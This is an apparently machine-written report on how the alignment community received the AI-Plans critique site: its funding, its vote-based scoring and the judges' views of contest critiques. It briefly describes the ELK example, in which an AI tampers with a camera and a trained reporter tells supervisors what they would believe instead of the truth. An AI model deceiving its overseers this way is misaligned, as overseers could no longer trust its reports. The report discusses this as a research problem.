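# How the AI alignment community received and criticized AI-Plans

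## What AI-Plans is and how it asked for support

AI-Plans is a website and small organization that Kabir Kumar founded in 2023. The website collects alignment plans, meaning proposals, papers and research agendas for making AI systems act as intended. Visitors can read a plan, post a critique of it and vote on other users' critiques. The organization also runs Critique-a-Thons, timed contests in which people write critiques for prize money. Its priorities have since changed, and in *Kabir Kumar's Shortform* Kumar put courses for corporate lawyers first and called alignment research a much lower priority.

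Most of the public discussion of AI-Plans took place on LessWrong, the EA Forum and Manifund. LessWrong is a forum for essays on reasoning and AI, and many alignment researchers post there. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. On Manifund, projects ask publicly for charitable funding and donors comment on them. Some of its money comes through regrantors, who each receive a budget from Manifund to grant to projects of their choice. Manifund publishes project descriptions and regrantors' write-ups, as *Manifund 2025 Regrants* explains, so anyone can read much of what funders told Kumar.

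### The problem and the three stages

Kumar announced AI-Plans on LessWrong in 2023, under the account name Iknownothing. Kumar complained that alignment plans were scattered across papers, blogs and company pages, so newcomers could not easily find out what the plans were or what was wrong with them. Kumar praised an existing reference site on AI safety but thought it too general for looking up a particular plan. In *Brief summary of ai-plans.com*, a 2023 post, Kumar wrote that it took a very long time to get an understanding of who was doing what in the field and how good each plan was. When a commenter questioned this, Kumar changed "an understanding" to the more modest "an idea".

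The project was to grow in three stages, starting with a compendium to which users could add plans and criticisms of them. Kumar at first expected to finish the compendium in about a week, adding around five plans a day. By the time of *Brief summary of ai-plans.com*, the target was up to 1,000 plans, the site held over 50, and the team was adding at least 20 a day. At 20 a day, the rest would have taken nearly seven weeks.

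In the second stage, which Kumar thought would take another 15 days, users would score the criticisms and the site would rank the plans. Kumar hoped the ranking would provide evidence against weak plans, which people pressing for regulation could use, and let scientists and engineers compare the companies they might work for. *Even briefer summary of ai-plans.com*, a condensed version of the same pitch, asks who would want to work for the company at the bottom of the leaderboard. It ends by asking LessWrong users what could go wrong and what would make them want to take part.

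The third stage, which Kumar estimated was about two months away, was monthly cash prizes. One would go to the highest-ranked plan and others to the users who had earned the most criticism points that month. Kumar expected the prizes to attract talented people who wanted some reward before committing to the field. He also wanted them to show how hard alignment is. If nobody claimed the money offered for a plan with fewer problems, he reasoned, the problem must be difficult. That inference holds only if the prize is big enough to draw serious attempts. The first prize money AI-Plans raised was $500, and it went to critiques written for a contest.

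### How the site scores a plan

AI-Plans ranks each plan entirely by votes on the comments beneath it, not on the plan itself. Kumar thought that judging a whole plan was hard and could go wrong in many ways, while judging a single criticism might be simpler. The team later argued that writing a critique takes less effort than developing a plan, and that voting on a critique takes less effort than writing one.

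Under the first design, users would post criticisms of plans and vote each other's criticisms up or down. A vote's weight would depend on the voter's karma, which users would earn by writing criticisms that scored well. The site would then rank plans by the total score of their criticisms, from lowest to highest. Researchers could start with a slightly heavier vote if they linked an account on a research platform such as OpenReview or the AI Alignment Forum and a moderator approved it.

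Kumar also planned defences against cheating. Users could not vote on their own criticisms, and the site would look for pairs of users whose votes on each other were suspiciously correlated. One version would have automatically reduced the weight of these users' votes for each other, though Kumar warned that this might be very complicated to program.

A bounty was also meant to steer critics towards plans that had received little criticism. Kumar described it in two inconsistent ways. In one, a plan's bounty was inversely proportional to its criticism points, so an uncriticized plan would have the largest bounty. In the other, which appears in both LessWrong summaries, a new plan starts with a bounty of zero, and plans with low bounties give critics the most points.

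The first ranking rule had an awkward consequence. Criticism could only push a plan down, so a plan that nobody had read would sit at the top of the list. Shortly after the first Critique-a-Thon, held in August 2023, Kumar told LessWrong readers that the site was no longer collecting criticisms alone. Users now filed each critique as either a Strength or a Vulnerability, and the rule became:

plan score = (sum of the scores of its Strengths) − (sum of the scores of its Vulnerabilities)

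Three invented plans show how the two rules differ. Plan A has Strengths worth 9 points in total and Vulnerabilities worth 6, Plan B has no critiques, and Plan C has only Vulnerabilities, worth 2. The first rule counts only Vulnerabilities and ranks the plans B, C, A. The second subtracts Vulnerabilities from Strengths, which gives A a score of 3, B a score of 0 and C a score of −2, so the plan with the most critiques moves from last place to first. Attention still affects the second ranking because the score is a sum, not an average. A plan with many mildly popular Strengths can beat a plan with one excellent Strength and no known flaw.

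The January 2024 request on Manifund describes this later rule in operation, with the addition that new plans always start at the top of the list. Karma still weighted the votes, and a leaderboard and badges rewarded active users. An author could also answer critics by choosing which critiques to address and posting a new version of the plan. In Kumar's original design, any criticism the author didn't select would carry over to the new version automatically, on the assumption that the author had no answer to it.

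### Four requests for money

AI-Plans asked for money on Manifund four times between mid-2023 and January 2024. The first request was for the compendium. Kumar proposed to spend 20% of the money on the developer, 20% on moderators, 20% on prizes, 10% on quality testing, 15% on a lawyer and 15% on a "red team" that would look for ways to abuse the site. The project still had no funding, and Kumar was also applying to Lightspeed Grants. Asked how the project might do harm, Kumar imagined someone "with more money than caution" seeing a promising plan at the top of the leaderboard and spending heavily on it to build a superintelligent AI. Austin Chen, who held a regrantor's budget and also approved projects for Manifund, declined to fund the request, doubting that many people would use the site.

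The second request, in July 2023, was much smaller. Kumar asked on Manifund for $500 in prizes for a ten-day contest starting on 1 August, split into five awards of between $50 and $200. Kumar called the contest and the site "unfunded passion projects" and said this would be their first outside money. The request raised the full $500, which the organizers later credited to a funder called AI Safety Strategy. Chen approved the project this time on the grounds that it fell within Manifund's scope and seemed unlikely to cause harm, a much weaker judgment than deciding that the site was worth funding.

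After two contests, the team returned to Manifund to ask for $10,000. This third request is undated, but the second contest took place in September 2023, so it belongs to the last months of that year. Most of the money was to pay the developers and the rest of the team for maintenance, improvements and outreach, and the remainder was for prizes. The first contest had drawn over 40 submissions and the second over 70. The organizers wrote that submissions had grown by 75% "with each round", though two contests allow only one such increase.

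The fourth request, in January 2024, sought money to pay team members and fund more contests. By then the team listed four co-founders and said six developers had joined. It said that if the project failed, the most likely causes would be poor coordination and a site design that didn't fit the mission, but called both extremely unlikely. The request raised $5,370.

Kumar's list of transactions on Manifund shows three project donations: $500 for the prize fund, then $5,000 and $370 for the January 2024 request. The first compendium request and the $10,000 request therefore raised nothing there, and the four requests raised $5,870 in total.

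The only other known funding for AI-Plans in this period was a gift of £4,000 (about $5,000) from a private donor, which the organizers reported in January 2024. They had put $2,000 of it towards prizes for the second and third contests and the rest towards building the site. They had not mentioned the gift in their $10,000 request, although the second contest was over by then. They gave no date for the gift, so they may have received it after the request and used it to cover prizes already promised.

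The size of the catalogue is also uncertain. The organizers reported over 50 plans in the early announcement, over 100 in July 2023 and over 180 in the $10,000 request, where they added that users were regularly posting more. In January 2024 they reported "100+" plans and over 150 critiques. The last two plan counts are compatible, but a team asking for money would normally quote its larger figure. The team may have removed plans, counted them differently or reused an old line, but it did not explain the difference in either request. The site probably held more than 100 plans at the start of 2024, far short of the 1,000 that Kumar had first aimed for.

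### Who commented, and who gave

Four people besides Kumar commented on the Manifund requests. Chen commented on three, refusing the first and approving the second and fourth. William Baird, whose profile reads "AI Safety Advocate", left a favourable sentence on each of the last two requests and gave the $370. Baird's Manifund record shows no other project donations, so Baird was a small supporter of one project, not a funder choosing among many.

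Greg Colbourn began a comment on the January 2024 request with "Supporting this" and almost certainly gave the $5,000, since Baird's gift accounts for the rest. Colbourn gave the unusual reason that the site helped to show how few workable plans exist. Anton Makiievskyi encouraged the $500 request and suggested a larger prize fund. Manifund lists many donations by Makiievskyi, including several to AI safety research but none to AI-Plans.

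There was also little discussion on LessWrong. In January 2024, Kumar found four posts about the project and gathered them under one tag (*AI-Plans (website)*, Kumar, 2024). All four were the project's own announcements or contest results, and Kumar missed at least one more of the same kind, *Brief summary of ai-plans.com*. A few readers replied to the 2023 announcements, and a member of the LessWrong team gave the most detailed response.

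Kumar is the only source for much of the praise from better-known people. In comments on the first request, Kumar reported that Kat Woods, a figure in the effective altruism community, "really wanted the site to exist", and that the alignment researcher Kristen Carlson liked it and had found several useful papers there. Kumar also listed Tom Everitt of DeepMind, Dan Hendrycks of xAI and Roman Yampolskiy as interested. The July 2023 request added Stuart Russell, and the $10,000 request mentioned researchers at DeepMind, xAI, Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge. None of these people commented on any of the four requests. Their interest may have been real, but it could have meant anything from a polite reply to regular use of the site. Kumar also mentioned two sceptics among the researchers contacted in the first week.

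Other supporters were involved in the project. Jonathan Ng, an alignment researcher whose endorsement Kumar cited, had joined the team. The $10,000 request listed four expert advisers. One of them, the cognitive scientist Seth Herd, had competed in the first contest, and another, the MIT postdoc Peter Park, had agreed to judge it. Their involvement is evidence that they thought the work was worth some of their time, but it does not make them independent reviewers.

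The organizers also chose which testimonials to publish. *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks*, which announces a later research programme, includes one from Martin Leitgab, who took part in an AI-Plans hackathon on testing AI systems. Leitgab praised the event's organization and made a claim that an outsider could check, that the team's project became a paper accepted by a workshop at ICML, a major machine learning conference.

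## Is one catalogue of alignment plans useful, and can it be done?

Supporters of AI-Plans agreed that alignment plans should be easy to find in one place, but they wanted a catalogue for different purposes. A good list of links would be enough for some of those purposes, but others require judgments that a voting site may not be able to provide.

### What supporters wanted it for

Kumar's first purpose, helping newcomers find out who is working on what, asks the least. It needs accurate summaries and no ranking at all.

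William Baird wrote under the $10,000 request that the site gave researchers an efficient way to compare plans and let observers see progress towards solving alignment. But comparison works only if the entries are the same kind of thing. A method for training honest models and a proposal for an international treaty don't compete, so a reader learns little from seeing that one scores 12 and the other 8.

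Progress is even harder to measure, because a plan's score changes with the attention it gets as well as with what people know about it. Suppose a plan has a score of 5 in January, and by June readers have found two flaws, each worth 4 points. The score is now −3, although everyone understands the plan better. Counting the flaws its author had fixed in successive versions would tell an observer more.

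Greg Colbourn thought the catalogue was useful because it helped to illustrate that there are "basically no viable AI Alignment plans for avoiding doom with short timelines", that is, if dangerously capable AI arrives within a few years. Colbourn saw getting more time as the only remaining option, and so favoured a pause or moratorium on AI development.

To prove that no viable plan exists, the catalogue would have to include every serious candidate, and someone would have to show that each has a flaw its authors cannot repair in the time left. Votes cannot establish either, and a low score means only that voters preferred the objections. Colbourn spoke only of illustrating the point, and a reader who finds serious unanswered objections under every well-known plan does have reason to worry. But anyone can add a plan to the site, so a large number of weak entries is little evidence that the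 best plans are weak.

Kumar also relayed praise from people who did not comment themselves. After less than a week of contacting researchers, Kumar reported that four were very interested. One was posting his own plans, one had asked Kumar to post a plan, one was writing a plan for the site, and the fourth, Jonathan Ng, joined the team. Kumar had already named Kat Woods as interested and later added the head of Apart Research, an AI safety research organization.

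Of these reports, only Kristen Carlson's describes a reader benefiting from the site, by finding several papers there. *Even briefer summary of ai-plans.com* mentions an unnamed researcher who found useful papers on the site, but this is probably Carlson again. This is some evidence that the site worked as a reading list, the purpose that needs neither critiques nor scores.

### Can outsiders understand the plans?

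Ruby, the LessWrong team member who answered the 2023 announcement at length, called the project a cool idea and had once considered something similar for LessWrong. Ruby nevertheless doubted that outsiders could criticize many of the plans well. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many plans depend on far more background than their text suggests.
2. Their authors cannot practically write all of it down.
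3. A critic who lacks the background will seldom say anything helpful.
4. So the useful critics are mostly people who do the work themselves or sit close to those who do.

For the first premise, Ruby cited the plans of Paul Christiano, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). At least one person had told Ruby that it took many hours of conversation with Christiano to understand one of his plans even decently well. For the second, Ruby cited ARC's document on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). Ruby put it at 200 pages and suspected that it still hadn't fully conveyed its ideas. These examples are weak evidence for a claim about "many" plans, since both concern the same researcher and one is second-hand. But the ELK document is public, so anyone can check how well it supports the argument.

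*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out the actions whose predicted video people like best. Some actions would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict that video correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The problem is how to train it to report such facts.

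One proposal is to train a "reporter", the part of the system that answers questions, on cases so simple that people know what happened, in the hope that it will also answer truthfully in hard cases. This could fail because the reporter might learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe, instead of learning to translate the system's own information into human terms. Both kinds of reporter give the same correct answers in training and differ only when the tampering is good enough to fool a viewer, so training doesn't guarantee the truthful one.

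A careful outsider can follow that objection without having met Christiano. Much of the document consists of such rounds, in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. This is close to what AI-Plans asks its users to do. The Alignment Research Center, in *ARC's first technical report*, called the document the clearest way to understand its work and invited questions "no matter how basic or confused". Its researchers evidently thought a text could explain much of the plan. But they also offered to answer questions throughout December, which is a written version of the conversation Ruby thought necessary.

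The example therefore supports a narrower worry than Ruby's. A newcomer who reads only the first proposal may well find a real flaw, but the authors probably describe it themselves a few pages later. Ruby's idea for a similar feature would help. Authors would list what a reader needs to know before engaging with their proposal, and Ruby expected some of those lists to be long.

### Does research come in the form of plans?

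Ruby's second objection was that "plan" and "criticism" are the wrong categories for much of the discussion. Many researchers are exploring one concept, or one technique for examining the inside of a neural network, that might be useful in some larger plan, rather than proposing a solution. Criticism is often narrower too. If a critic says that an author assumes X when nobody knows whether X is true, the sensible response is to investigate X rather than rewrite the plan to avoid the assumption.

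The design of AI-Plans makes open questions awkward to handle. Authors answer critiques by posting a new version of the plan, so an open question would be treated as a flaw that has or hasn't been fixed.

The ELK document is hard to catalogue as one plan because it describes an open problem that its authors consider central to alignment, and it rejects many of the strategies it discusses. If someone filed it as one plan, users could fill the page with Vulnerabilities that apply only to the rejected strategies.

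Ruby suggested testing the format by trying to fit the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) dialogues into it. Kumar replied but did not address this suggestion. MIRI (2021) published the dialogues as deliberately unedited chatroom logs in which its researchers argue with people from other groups, mostly about how hard alignment is and how AI will advance.

Some of the material fits a catalogue. Richard Ngo, for example, expressed optimism about training AI agents by rewarding them for doing well on bounded tasks, probably with human feedback. A user could enter that as a plan and list the replies from Eliezer Yudkowsky and others beneath it.

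Yudkowsky's central argument fits less well because it objects to a whole class of plans. It concerns any AI system able to perform a "pivotal act", an action that stops every later AI system from destroying the world. Yudkowsky held that every such act likely to work requires a powerful search for high-scoring courses of action, and that this kind of search is dangerous by default. A user would have to post this objection under each plan in the class, and voters would score the same argument repeatedly, perhaps differently each time.

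Ngo then doubted that Yudkowsky's concept was much use for making predictions about such systems. AI-Plans had no proper place for a critique of a critique like this one. In January 2024, the team listed "sub critiques" among the features of a rebuild it had not finished.

The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano is the hardest to fit into a catalogue of plans. Christiano expected developers to scale up existing technology steadily, with gradual and predictable effects, while Yudkowsky expected the decisive advance to come as a surprise and then move very fast. A plan to learn from weaker systems before building stronger ones looks much better if Christiano is right, but revising the plan cannot settle which of them is.

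The format would capture a few proposals from the dialogues but lose most of the disagreements that determine whether those proposals are any good. This hardly matters to a newcomer, for whom a link to the logs is enough, but it matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to compare plans by score. Two voters who agree about everything a plan's author wrote may still score it in opposite ways because they disagree about how AI will advance.

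### Kumar's reply and the two sceptics

Kumar replied to Ruby after the first Critique-a-Thon, addressing only the point about context. Kumar wrote that if readers can't understand a plan without long conversations with its author, that is "a vulnerability in communication". In Kumar's view, people who seriously intend to solve the alignment problem should make clear what their plan is, which problems it addresses, and how and why it would solve them. If a plan is unclear, a user can say so on the site and the author can improve the text.

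This is a good answer to careless or evasive writing. It also gives newcomers something useful to do, because authors benefit from hearing exactly where a reader got lost. It is weaker against Ruby's second premise, that authors often practically can't write everything down, which may be right even if Kumar is also right that they should. A lost reader may also be unable to tell whether the text is bad or the subject is hard. If such readers file their confusion as a Vulnerability, difficult plans lose points just as muddled ones do, and the ranking starts to measure how easy plans are to read.

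The reply does not answer Ruby's second objection, because a study of one question is not a plan, however clearly it is written. The labels Strength and Vulnerability don't help either, because both are judgments of a plan, and neither fits a comment that everything depends on a fact nobody knows yet.

Two researchers had already raised more basic doubts. Kumar told Austin Chen that almost every alignment researcher he had spoken to was enthusiastic. He said the two exceptions thought either that alignment is impossible or that nobody can judge a plan because nobody can test it. Kumar called these points very important and said he was looking into them seriously, but he did not name the two researchers or give their reasoning.

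If the first doubt is right and every plan must fail, the catalogue could not help anyone find a good one. It would still serve Colbourn's purpose, because someone who believes that every plan must fail has good reason to want the failures displayed.

The second doubt counts against every purpose that depends on judging plans, including Colbourn's, but it is too strong. A critic can sometimes refute a plan without an experiment, as the vault example shows. That example succeeds because Christiano and colleagues demand a strategy that works even in the worst case, so one plausible failure is enough to reject it, however unlikely. A developer who claims only that a method will *probably* work can accept the same counterexample and keep the method. Settling that dispute requires evidence about how real systems behave.

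The sceptic's point therefore applies more to praise than to criticism. A critic can show by argument alone that a plan has a gap, but rarely that it would succeed. So when Kumar added Strengths to the ranking, he made the scores rely more on the kind of judgment the sceptic thought impossible.

### A catalogue or a shared plan?

Brandon, an EA Forum author who came to AI safety from entrepreneurship and strategy, argued in 2025 that the field needs one central plan. Brandon had asked about 30 people at an effective altruism conference what the overall plan was and found no consensus. Brandon proposed that the community keep one high-level plan public and replace it whenever someone produces a better one. Critics should ideally offer an alternative, because in Brandon's view a flawed plan is better than none and its visible flaws attract people and money to fix them.

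A shared plan is different from a catalogue of plans. Brandon tests a plan by asking whether AI would be safe if the people working on the plan fully succeeded. His answer is no even if researchers invent a way to control a hostile superintelligent system, because someone would still have to make every developer in the world use it. On AI-Plans, a proposal for such a method could earn a high score for doing its own job well, and so could every other entry, while nobody worked on enforcement. Readers of a shared plan would see that enforcement was missing, but readers of a catalogue wouldn't unless somebody listed what the plans must achieve together.

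In an appendix, Brandon reviewed organizations that might already have supplied the central plan, including AI-Plans. Brandon credited it with having done much of the work on the logistics of voting on plans, and suggested that it could become "a crucial piece" of the process for improving the shared plan. Brandon proposed hosting the plan on the EA Forum, mainly because people already gathered there, and called AI-Plans a solid alternative. For a first version of the plan itself, Brandon favoured *A Narrow Path*, a proposal for a long international halt to the development of superintelligence, and did not pick out any entry on AI-Plans. Brandon found no team information on the site's about page, asked in the comments who ran it, and later booked a call with Kumar.

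Another commenter offered a guide from BlueDot Impact (2025), which runs courses on AI safety, as a step towards a central plan. Its author read more than 50 plans and interviewed more than ten researchers. The guide groups plans by strategy, such as international agreements not to build dangerous systems, or better defences for society. One essay that describes several routes to success appears under four headings, with a different scenario under each. This addresses part of Ruby's worry about categories, because a document no longer has to count as one plan. The guide also shows that one person can produce a useful overview in about 100 hours, though it lacks public critiques and scores and covers far fewer plans than Kumar wanted.

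The guide also questions whether one plan should win. BlueDot Impact favoured several groups pursuing different strategies at once with loose coordination, since nobody knows which will prove workable and some strategies help each other. For example, an agreement that deters reckless developers gives careful ones more time for safety research. Brandon had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that if spreading effort widely is best, the community should adopt that as its plan. The help one plan gives another is harder to account for on AI-Plans, which scores each entry separately. A proposal whose main value is to give other researchers more time gets no credit for it unless a user posts that as a Strength.

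## Are the critiques good, and do they help newcomers into research?

The scores on AI-Plans can be no better than the critiques behind them. In *AI-Plans.com a contributable compendium*, Kumar argued for relying on critiques because judging one "might be less complicated" than judging a whole plan. This is plausible for some questions. A reader can often check whether a critic has described a plan correctly without knowing whether the plan would work. But to decide how much a flaw matters, the reader has to know what the rest of the plan depends on, which is most of the work of judging the plan.

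In June 2023, Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist who later advised AI-Plans, pointed out that an excellent critique may concern a minor flaw in an excellent plan. If voters give 20 points to a superb critique of a small flaw in plan A, and 4 points to a clumsy critique of a fatal flaw in plan B, plan A scores −20 and plan B scores −4, so the better plan ranks lower.

AI-Plans later collected some of the information needed to fix this. Several entries in the December 2023 Critique-a-Thon included the critic's estimate, from 0 to 100, of how important the point would be if true. Lorenzo Venieri gave 90 to the objection that the written values in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method may be too vague, while another entrant gave 30 to an objection to a DeepMind method. The scoring rule that the team described a month later did not use these estimates. If it had, critics would have had a reason to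 inflate them.

### Who should vote first?

Ruby saw a chicken-and-egg problem in voting on criticisms. Votes push good criticisms to the top only if the first voters have good judgment, and a new site has no record of whose judgment is good.

Kumar's partial answer was to give a head start to researchers who linked an outside account. Writing as Iknownothing (2023) in *An overview of the points system*, he suggested perhaps 50 to 100 karma. People without published research could earn 5 karma by passing a short timed quiz. Karma multiplied a user's vote, so a researcher's first vote would count 10 to 20 times as much as a quiz-taker's. Kumar wanted to limit the head start because people who do good research may not be good at judging criticism. That caution is sensible, but it also means that checking research records doesn't identify the voters Ruby had in mind.

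Zoltan Foris, who had designed and run a similar system, expected the karma rule to go wrong later as well. He argued that because people upvote more readily than they downvote, a weak critic who posted often enough would end up "a superstar". Foris suggested discounting the upvotes on the worse half of each month's critiques. In his example, the worst of 800 critiques has 10 points of upvotes and 15 of downvotes. Discounting almost all of its upvotes would lower its score from −5 to about −15. Kumar agreed that rewarding bad criticism would defeat the purpose of the points. The January 2024 description of the karma system in Manifund's *AI-Plans.com* doesn't mention this discount.

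### How the contests tried to secure quality

The Critique-a-Thons relied less on votes. Participants worked through a set procedure, and people with some expertise judged the results.

The first contest ran for ten days in August 2023, on a timetable that Kumar posted on Manifund. Participants spent two days compiling a list of ways alignment plans can fail. Over the next two days, they each chose a few plans and identified up to five of these vulnerabilities in each, citing evidence from the plan and stating their confidence as a percentage. Then they debated in pairs for four days, one person defending the proposed vulnerabilities and the other questioning them. They swapped sides on the second day and changed partners on the fourth. They spent the final two days looking for faulty logic and missing evidence in each other's arguments.

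The organizers allowed a week for judging. They asked for critiques that represented the plan accurately, identified a precise problem, explained it clearly, gave evidence and raised something new. The prizes were $200, $125 and $75, with two honourable mentions of $50.

The organizers narrowed the 40-odd entries to 11 finalists. After the contest, Kumar was still asking LessWrong users to help judge them. Peter Park, the MIT postdoc, had already helped, as had Aishwarya G, who facilitated a BlueDot Impact course on AI governance, and some independent alignment researchers.

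The organizers doubled the prize fund to $1,000 for the September contest and asked for Strengths as well as Vulnerabilities. These changes could explain much of the rise to more than 70 submissions. Before the December contest, a participant who had also helped AI-Plans and admitted a bias towards optimism wrote on LessWrong that engagement in the previous contest had been "very low". Both accounts could be true if a few people each submitted many critiques.

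The December contest had two stages. In the first, AI-Plans paid $100, $60 and $40 to the people who added the most critiques to the site, excluding any that had been voted below zero. This filter was weak because the site had few voters, and a careless critique that nobody voted on still counted. In the second stage, pairs debated a proposed Strength or Vulnerability, swapped sides the next day and wrote up their conclusions, for prizes of $400, $250 and $150.

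The organizers argued that swapping sides helps people who know little about a topic, since they can reuse a better-informed opponent's points the next day. This works only if one of the two knows the decisive point. Kumar relied on the same method in January 2024, when AI-Plans announced a Law-a-thon on new AI policies. A commenter on *AI Law-a-Thon* objected that its example, using advances in "machine unlearning" to strengthen people's right to have their data forgotten, ignored existing copyright and data-protection law. Iknownothing replied that people arguing against a proposal could raise this objection in the debate stage, and might reach the commenter's conclusion. That may be a fair way to run a debate, but it leaves the organizers' own example uncorrected unless someone who knows the law takes part.

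### What the expert judges thought

The December results are the best public evidence of the critiques' quality, because the organizers published 15 critiques of eight plans with the judges' scores and remarks. The five judges were Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Ramana Kumar, a researcher at DeepMind; Park; Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French organization EffiSciences; and an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab. They read the entries without seeing the entrants' names. Most gave separate marks out of ten for accuracy and communication, while Soares usually gave one overall rating.

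Venieri won with a critique of a DeepMind paper on training language models from human preferences. The usual method trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper's method, IPO, trains the language model directly on people's comparisons and limits how far it can move from its starting point. Venieri argued that IPO could keep the model from fitting the comparisons too closely, but would not settle whose values to use when people disagree. Venieri also argued that without a separate reward model, researchers would find it harder to work out what the system had learned to favour.

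Ramana Kumar gave this critique 9 for both accuracy and communication, and Park praised it as concise but comprehensive. Soares gave it 5, calling it "an actual critique" that said too little about preventing AI from killing everyone. The anonymous judge found a lot of useful information but also "several false or ungrounded claims". The published remarks don't identify those claims, so a newcomer reading the contest's best entry can't tell which parts to distrust.

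The judges disagreed more sharply about other entries. Two critiques concerned an OpenAI paper on "weak-to-strong generalization", in which a weaker model labels the data used to train a stronger one. OpenAI meant this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The participants Momom2 and AIPanic praised the paper's experiments and restraint, but thought its chess test was too narrow and the models had probably seen some of the test material before. Segerie agreed with their analysis. Soares thought they were wrong about the chess and had missed the main problems, and the anonymous judge called them far too pessimistic, because the stronger model had not simply copied the weaker one's errors.

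The participant Tetraspace wrote a critique raising the worry behind the ELK document, that training may produce a model that flatters its supervisor instead of an honest one. Segerie found the critique unclear, and the anonymous judge thought it used the wrong concepts. But Soares rated it slightly above the one by Momom2 and AIPanic because Tetraspace had at least tried to reach the deeper problem.

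The widest gap in scores was for a critique of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to build only AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of safety. A participant called Alvin objected that such proofs rest on simplified descriptions of the world, which a superintelligent system might exploit. Segerie gave the critique 8.5 for accuracy and Soares gave it 0. Soares thought the right objection was that no provable statement about a capable system would convince us that it is safe. Park declined to rate the critique because Tegmark was his mentor.

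| Critique | Ramana Kumar | Park | Segerie | Soares | Anonymous judge | Published mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venieri on IPO | 9, 9 | 8.5, 9 | 8, 5 | 5 | 5, 9 | 7.5 |
| Momom2 and AIPanic on weak-to-strong | 9, 9 | – | 7, 7 | 2 | 4, 6 | 6.3 |
| Tetraspace on weak-to-strong | –, 5 | – | 4.5, 4 | 3 | 2, 3 | 3.6 |
| Alvin on provable safety | – | declined | 8.5, 8 | 0 | – | 5.5 |

*Pairs of marks are for accuracy, then communication.*

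Soares rated 14 of the 15 critiques and gave none more than 5. His average was 2.5, and he usually complained that they were too shallow. He wanted critiques to address which of the hardest alignment problems a method might solve, whereas a judge could give a sound summary of a paper high marks for accuracy and communication.

These disagreements are a problem for Kumar's premise. Judging a critique may still be easier than judging a plan, but a handful of experts still didn't agree. The disagreements also make it harder to solve Ruby's puzzle by finding qualified voters, because a site whose first voters shared Soares's standards would have ranked the two weak-to-strong critiques in the opposite order from one whose first voters agreed with Segerie.

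The published means also depended on which judges read each entry. The organizers averaged all the marks, so Soares's single rating counted half as much as the two ratings another judge gave. They awarded third place to Momom2 and AIPanic for the third-highest mean, 6.286, although they listed means of 6.7 and 6.4 for two other critiques by Alvin. They did not explain the discrepancy.

### Would authors welcome the critiques?

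Ruby also predicted that many authors would feel that the criticisms of their plans "miss the point and are kind of annoying", and would not obviously want to be ranked. Ruby was talking about authors whose plans somebody else had posted. Kumar could reply that quite a few researchers had posted their own plans on the site, but those researchers chose to take part, so they aren't good evidence of how the other authors would feel.

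The judges' remarks give Ruby some support. Segerie thought one critique, of a paper on how AI agents might learn which social rules matter, was "probably missing the point". Soares complained that another critique of the same paper raised only deception, already a very common worry in discussions of AI risk. A contest that begins with a checklist of common vulnerabilities, as the August one did, would tend to produce such objections, and a plan's author has probably heard them before.

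The judges had not written the plans, though, and the organizers published no author responses for seven of the eight. The exception is *Cyborgism*, which proposes that people use language models to speed up their own alignment research. According to the organizers, NicholasKees and janus wrote both the plan and its critique, which took second place with a mean score of 6.9. That fits Ruby's view that the most useful critics are close to the work, but it doesn't show how authors react to critiques from strangers.

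### An easy way into research?

The January 2024 funding request said that AI-Plans made it "much easier to contribute to AI Safety research" and gave newcomers credentials in the form of badges and a place on the leaderboard. There is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

Ten people signed up for the August contest within hours of the announcement, and Kumar later reported 20. When Anton Makiievskyi suggested a higher goal for the prize fund, Kumar replied that more than 13 people had joined with no prize at all, and that a modest target made a prize more likely. Kumar added that extra money might at some point be better spent on paying the researchers who judged entries. That was probably the better use, since the December scores depended so much on which judges read an entry. Makiievskyi praised the initiative and thought regrantors should find it easy to approve,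 but no one had submitted any feedback yet, and he was only hoping it would be high-quality.

The participant who complained of low engagement also thought the bar to entry was "pretty low". They said that anyone who had followed AI safety blogs or forums for several months probably had something to contribute, and that the contest would let them test their opinions on a practical problem. But they considered the site still too rough for quickly checking whether an approach deserved any effort. Kumar said that during the August contest, several people had called the list of vulnerabilities useful and wondered why nobody had made one before.

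Some entrants were not newcomers. Herd was already a researcher when he competed in August, and NicholasKees and janus critiqued a plan they had published themselves. For beginners, the most valuable part of the December contest was probably the chance to have Soares or a DeepMind researcher read their work, which is hard to get elsewhere. But much of the published feedback was only a number or a short remark such as "too shallow", and beginners could learn little from that.

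There is no public record of a Critique-a-Thon participant who went on to a research job or project because of the contest, or of an employer or funder who counted a badge in someone's favor. In *Sponsorships*, a set of planning notes for a research programme, the organizers wrote that several teams from their later hackathons had kept working together and that one was presenting at ICML. Those teams were building and running tests of AI systems, so their success is evidence for the value of the hackathons, not of the Critique-a-Thons.

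### Only one plan above zero

Scott Wofford, who works on ways to control AI systems, looked at the site after reading Brandon's 2025 essay on a central plan. Wofford reported in an EA Forum comment that only one plan had more than zero "karma". Karma on AI-Plans belongs to users, so Wofford must have meant the plans' scores. Wofford took this as evidence for Brandon's complaint that the community offers great critiques but few replacements.

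The scores alone can't support that conclusion. A plan with Strengths worth 5 and 3 and Vulnerabilities worth 6 and 4 scores −2. It therefore ranks below an unreviewed plan, which scores 0, even though readers know of no strengths in the unreviewed plan.

Wofford did not report how many of the other plans scored below zero and how many scored exactly zero. If most were below zero, voters had given more weight to objections than to merits, which would fit Wofford's reading. If most were at zero, it is more likely that few people had reviewed or voted on them, and that the site was short of critiques as well as good plans. In January 2024 the site averaged only about 1.5 critiques per plan, so many plans could easily have had none.

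A negative score means that voters found some objection persuasive and that the objection is worth reading. But readers can't tell from the score whether the flaw is fatal, whether the author could fix it, or whether the plan is worse than the unreviewed plans listed near it. AI-Plans could remove some of this ambiguity by listing unreviewed plans separately and showing the number of critiques and voters beside each score.

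## Will people use the site, and does the organization have a clear focus?

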